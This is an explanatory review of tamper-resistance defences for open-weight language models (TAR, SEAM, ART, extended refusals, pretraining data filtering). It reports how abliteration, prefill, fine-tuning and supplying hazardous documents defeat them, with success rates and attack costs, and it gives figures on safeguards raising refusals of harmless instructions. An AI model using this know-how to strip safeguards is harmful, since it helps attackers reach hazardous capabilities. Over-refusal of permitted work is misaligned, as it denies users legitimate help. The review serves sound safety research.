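Ordinary refusal training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Extended-refusal training teaches the model to decline at greater length, which spreads the refusal signal over more tokens. In one test cited by *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, abliteration lowered the refusal rates of models trained this way by at most 10%, compared with 70–80% for ordinary models.

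Another defence erases the model's refusal direction during training and adjusts the weights until the model refuses anyway, so the model must learn to refuse without that direction. On Llama 3 8B, this kind of training cut the success rate of a direction-erasing attack from 53% to 10%. A related method, which erases the direction at random during training, cut attack success by about 95% in relative terms.

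These defences may work only against attacks that look for a refusal direction in the usual way. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites an experiment in which training one model to resist attacks moved its refusal signal to an earlier layer without spreading it more widely. An attacker who searched every layer could presumably find it again. The optimisation-based edit doesn't look for a direction, so it might avoid the defence completely.

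Developers can also try to mislead the attacker. One defence adds decoy directions that spoil the attacker's comparison of harmful and harmless requests. It cut the success rate of one weight edit on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. Another lets the attacker remove refusals but makes most of the model's answers to hazardous requests false, which could work well against someone who lacks the expertise to check them.

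### How tamper-resistant training works

Ordinary refusal training optimises only a model's current behaviour, while tamper-resistant training also optimises how it would behave after an attack. Suppose two models each refuse 98% of harmful requests, but after 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning one refuses 5% and the other 80%. Both would score the same under ordinary training, but the second would score higher under tamper-resistant training.

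The best-known version is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The developer starts by adding an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. In each later round, the training program simulates a short fine-tuning attack, measures how unsafe the attacked model is, and adjusts the original weights so that the attack would achieve less. If θ stands for the weights, the program tries to minimise

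λ₁ × (average harm after an attack on θ) + λ₂ × (damage to θ on harmless text),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between safety and usefulness. The damage term includes errors in predicting harmless text and changes in the model's internal activity.

TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift d, so the attacked weights are θ + d. It computes a correction that would make θ + d safer and applies it to θ. An exact calculation of how each original weight affects the attacked model would require tracing that weight's effect through every step of the attack.

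The results depended heavily on how the program measured harm. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's training error as large as possible, the error rose sharply for a few steps and then fell quickly, so the training had only delayed the attack. For hazardous knowledge, they got better results by rewarding uncertainty in the attacked model's predictions, which eventually blocked the simulated attack from start to finish. For refusals, they used direct preference optimisation.

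The team tested TAR against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, including many they had not used in training, and reported that the safeguard withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps. They added some of the attacks after finding that these broke earlier versions of TAR. This made the tests harder, but it also means that some of the attacks helped shape the final method. The team considered only attackers who fine-tune the model, not those who attack through the prompt.

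O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) did not use TAR as a comparison in *Deep Ignorance* because TAR was expensive and delicate to train. They cite two earlier studies in which it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable.

### How self-destructing models work

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes a safeguard called SEAM, which makes a model worse at everything else if someone fine-tunes it to give harmful answers. SEAM arranges the weights so that the gradients, or training corrections, for harmful and harmless text point in opposite directions.

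If gₐ is the gradient for harmful text and g_b the gradient for harmless text, a small fine-tuning step of size η on harmful text changes the error on harmless text by about

−η × (gₐ · g_b).

Suppose both gradients have length 1. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3, a harmful fine-tuning step of size η lowers the error on harmless text by 0.3η, slightly improving the model's ordinary performance. If SEAM has changed the cosine to −0.8, the same step raises the error by 0.8η. This approximation holds only for small steps, because the gradients change as the weights change.

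SEAM also trains the model to make harmful answers less likely, because a short attack might not damage the model enough to matter. An attacker then needs more steps to bring those answers back, and each step does more damage. A third part of the training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, which also helps preserve its ordinary abilities.

Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They report that mild attacks produced little harmful behaviour and intense attacks made the models unusable. The defender and the attacker used different examples from the same dataset, BeaverTails, so the result is weaker evidence about an attacker with a different kind of harmful data.

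### Attacks that TAR and SEAM were not built for

Abliteration doesn't follow the gradient for harmful text, so there is no reason to expect it to trigger SEAM's trap. It also isn't one of the attacks TAR simulates. Kuo and colleagues applied both safeguards to Llama 3.1 8B and attacked the protected models with the same generic prefill and 96 weight edits they had used on the unprotected model. The table gives the percentage of requests answered, again combining the successes of all 96 edits.

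| Test set | Safeguard | No attack | Prefill | Abliteration | Both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2 | 6 | 73 | 73 |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5 | 9 | 26 | 28 |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0 | 7 | 96 | 88 |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4 | 13 | 62 | 43 |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1 | 10 | 93 | 87 |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29 | 27 | 33 | 38 |

SEAM gave very little protection against abliteration. On AdvBench and HarmBench, the SEAM model's rates were within 4 percentage points of the unprotected model's. The trap also barely worked, since one weight edit lowered the SEAM model's MMLU score only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

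TAR did better, but its HarmBench figure of 33% for all 96 edits is doubtful. A second table in the same paper, which shows how success rises with the number of edits, gives 77% for all 96 and 52% for five chosen at random. Trying more edits can't reduce the number of requests answered, so the 33% and the 52% can't come from the same experiment. The two tables also differ on AdvBench (62% and 68%), but they match on BeaverTails and on all the results for SEAM.

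Even the BeaverTails result for TAR is uncertain. When the team tested abliteration on other BeaverTails questions with a different judge, the success rate was 83% against TAR, rather than 26%, and 98% against SEAM. A more lenient judge might account for much of the difference, but the tests don't yet show that TAR works, because it blocked most attacks according to one judge and few according to the other.

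TAR's protection also depended on the model. With TAR, abliteration succeeded on 16% of BeaverTails requests to a small Llama model and 76% of those to a small Gemma model. SEAM was unusually weak against prefilling on a small Qwen model, where the generic prefill raised success from 1% to 34%.

The same team tried a mild fine-tuning attack, which both safeguards were meant to resist. The attack succeeded on 50.4% of requests to the TAR model and 73.4% of requests to the SEAM model, compared with 76.6% for the unprotected model. Most of the attack's training data consisted of harmless examples, which may have repaired some of the damage that SEAM was supposed to cause.

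Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions of both safeguards, using a different dataset from the original SEAM study. Better-trained versions might have held up better. But the gap between SEAM's claims and these results is large, and the unprotected knowledge was still in the weights in every case.

### Adding abliteration to the training

Kuo and colleagues then developed their own defence, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). During training, ART finds a refusal direction in each layer and chooses the edit that makes harmful answers most likely. It then adjusts the original weights to make those answers less likely after the edit. ART is much like TAR, but uses a weight edit in place of simulated fine-tuning.

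On a small Gemma model, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to existing safeguards lowered the rate from 80% to 64% for SEAM and from 76% to 55% for TAR. The paper summarises the reductions as 10–20%, but these are percentage points.

On Llama 3.1 8B, ART alone lowered abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% and did nothing against fine-tuning. The combination of TAR and ART held up best across the two attacks, but abliteration still succeeded on 67% of requests and fine-tuning on 43%, so an attacker who can choose either would get answers to at least two-thirds. ART's training also used much the same kind of edit as its test, and a different kind might succeed more often.

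### What these defences cost in ordinary performance

TAR lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%, while SEAM lowered it to 63.0%. Corrected for guessing on a four-option test, these scores suggest that the model could answer about 57% of the questions without guessing when it had no added safeguard, 51% with SEAM and 30% with TAR. By this estimate, TAR cut that share nearly in half.

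Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR preserved general ability about as well as other safeguards. The two teams' results may differ because of the models, data and settings they used. A loss of general ability also complicates the attack results, because a judge will find fewer harmful answers if the model has become worse at writing answers.

Both safeguards made the 8B model refuse harmless instructions more often, raising the rate from 0.1% to 2.6% with SEAM and 2.4% with TAR. A 1B model with TAR refused 5.4%.

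ART had a mixed effect on refusals of harmless instructions. On the small Gemma model, it raised the refusal rate from 0% to 11% when used alone and from 3% to 9% when added to SEAM. When added to TAR, it lowered the rate from 13.5% to 5%. Answer quality, measured by similarity to reference answers, changed little and sometimes improved.

These are the best available figures for how much training under simulated abliteration is likely to reduce a model's ordinary ability, because the summary of earlier methods in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* gives attack results but no ability scores. It gives no ability scores for extended refusals either.

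### Keeping hazardous text out of pretraining

Pretraining data filtering is meant to keep a model from learning hazardous material at all. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on all the text and others on versions with documents about biological threats removed.

The filter began with a list of technical terms taken from research papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need checking and went straight into the training data. In the stricter version, the team discarded all the flagged documents. In the other, a small language model reviewed some of them and put the harmless ones back. The review used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model.

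The team measured the effect with the biology part of WMDP, the test of related but harmless knowledge. When the filtered models had to complete an answer without seeing a list of options, they scored no better than chance. On multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activity when a hazardous subject comes up.

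Filtering was much harder to undo. The filtered models substantially resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of threat-related biology text over as many as 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred. Even fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly weakened circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

These models had no refusal training, so abliteration had no refusals to remove. The team also tried attacks that directly altered the models' internal activity. These raised scores on multiple-choice questions but not on questions without options, which suggests the attacks may have helped the models guess from the options without giving them the missing facts.

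The filtered models showed no loss of ability outside biology, but the stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in the final stage, and many of those documents were harmless. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that worked on the study, predicts in its *Deep Ignorance* post that better filters could remove far less and preserve even more ability.

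A developer also has to choose the filter before pretraining, the most expensive part of training, so filtering cannot help a model that is already pretrained. Casper and colleagues note that the developer may discover only at the end of a long run that the filter missed something, and may then have to start again.

### Hazardous text supplied by the user

A model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from summaries of scientific papers and asked each question with and without its summary. With the summary, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered model. Someone who has the right document, or connects the model to a search tool that can find it, can therefore get around some of the filtering without changing any weights.

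Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this. The model had trouble using hazardous text even when the text contained the answer. But none of the defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. Circuit breaking is another safeguard an attacker can remove, so it adds less protection to a downloaded model than the first result suggests.

Supplying a document helps an attacker most when the information is easy to find but hard to understand. An attacker who can't find the document is still limited by the model's lack of knowledge, while one who can easily find and follow it may not need the model.

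### How much fine-tuning is enough

Ten thousand steps is a small amount of training. It uses 300 million tokens, less than 0.06% of the 550 billion used to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filtering would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already has suitable text. A single fine-tuning run took close to 10 hours on one advanced graphics processor, or about $50 at $5 an hour. Removing refusals from a model of similar size costs even less.

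An attacker's training text may cost much more than the computing. The WMDP test and its accompanying collections of fairly harmless documents cost over $200,000 to develop. From this, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good training material could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help. The estimate is rough because they don't know how much material an attacker would need. Most of the cost would disappear if somebody else published a suitable collection.

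Some public statements about the study were less cautious. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." That holds at most for the amount of training the team tried. AISI, which also took part, was more careful in 2025, saying that filtering could be more than ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added later.

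### The October 2026 study of protein models

A later study by Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers from AISI and Oxford, examined protein language models, a case where suitable training data is easy to get. These models predict missing parts of protein sequences much as ordinary language models predict words, and scientists use them to study and design proteins. Developers often publish the weights. The models don't refuse requests, so filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards a developer can build into them.

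The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without data on viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and had little effect on other proteins. One task was to predict how mutations change a protein. As model size increased, the filtered models gained only about 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

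Fine-tuning on the missing data undid the protection. It restored nearly all the lost performance on viral proteins, and the computing cost less than $80 even for the largest model. It also slightly reduced performance on other proteins. In October 2026, AISI summarised the safeguard as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning."

This result and *Deep Ignorance* conflict less than they appear to. In both, the computing needed to undo the filter costs under $100, and the main difference is the data. Most of the relevant protein sequences are public, whereas good text on biological threats may be scarce and expensive to assemble. Restricting access to the data could therefore make filtering more durable.

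Undoing the filter also took more resources as model size increased, and Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. But they tested only one model design, with a single training run for each combination of size and filter. They also measured how well the models predicted properties of proteins, not whether somebody could use the models to cause harm. Attacks that need fewer resources than fine-tuning may also exist.

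### Why filtering suits facts better than general skills

Filtering training data works best when a harmful ability depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. Removing those documents leaves the model few other ways to learn the facts, and most of its useful knowledge comes from the documents that remain. According to Casper and colleagues, the evidence so far suggests that filtering gives more lasting protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering rather than only a narrow topic.

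Success may also depend on the details of the filter. The same paper notes that Wallace and colleagues found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why one filter worked and another did not.

Filtering training data is less suited to changing a model's general behaviour, because a model doesn't need specialised facts to write an insult or to try to help with a harmful request. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data with toxic and other harmful text removed, and found they were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harm than unfiltered models. Some researchers think a model needs to see examples of harmful behaviour to learn how to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is true of behaviour but not of scientific knowledge.

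Programming poses a different problem because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. To fix a security flaw, a programmer has to recognise it and understand what an attacker could do with it. A filter that removed everything relevant to hacking would also remove much of what a model needs to write secure software. A narrower filter might remove finished attack programs, but a model good at programming could still work out how to write one. Casper and colleagues describe the use of filtering for such skills as an open question.

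Another method tries to confine dangerous knowledge to a small set of a model's parameters during training, so that the developer can delete those parameters before release. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run can then produce both a complete model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. A company could give security teams the complete model through a hosted service and publish only the reduced weights. Developers would still need a way to separate hacking from ordinary programming.
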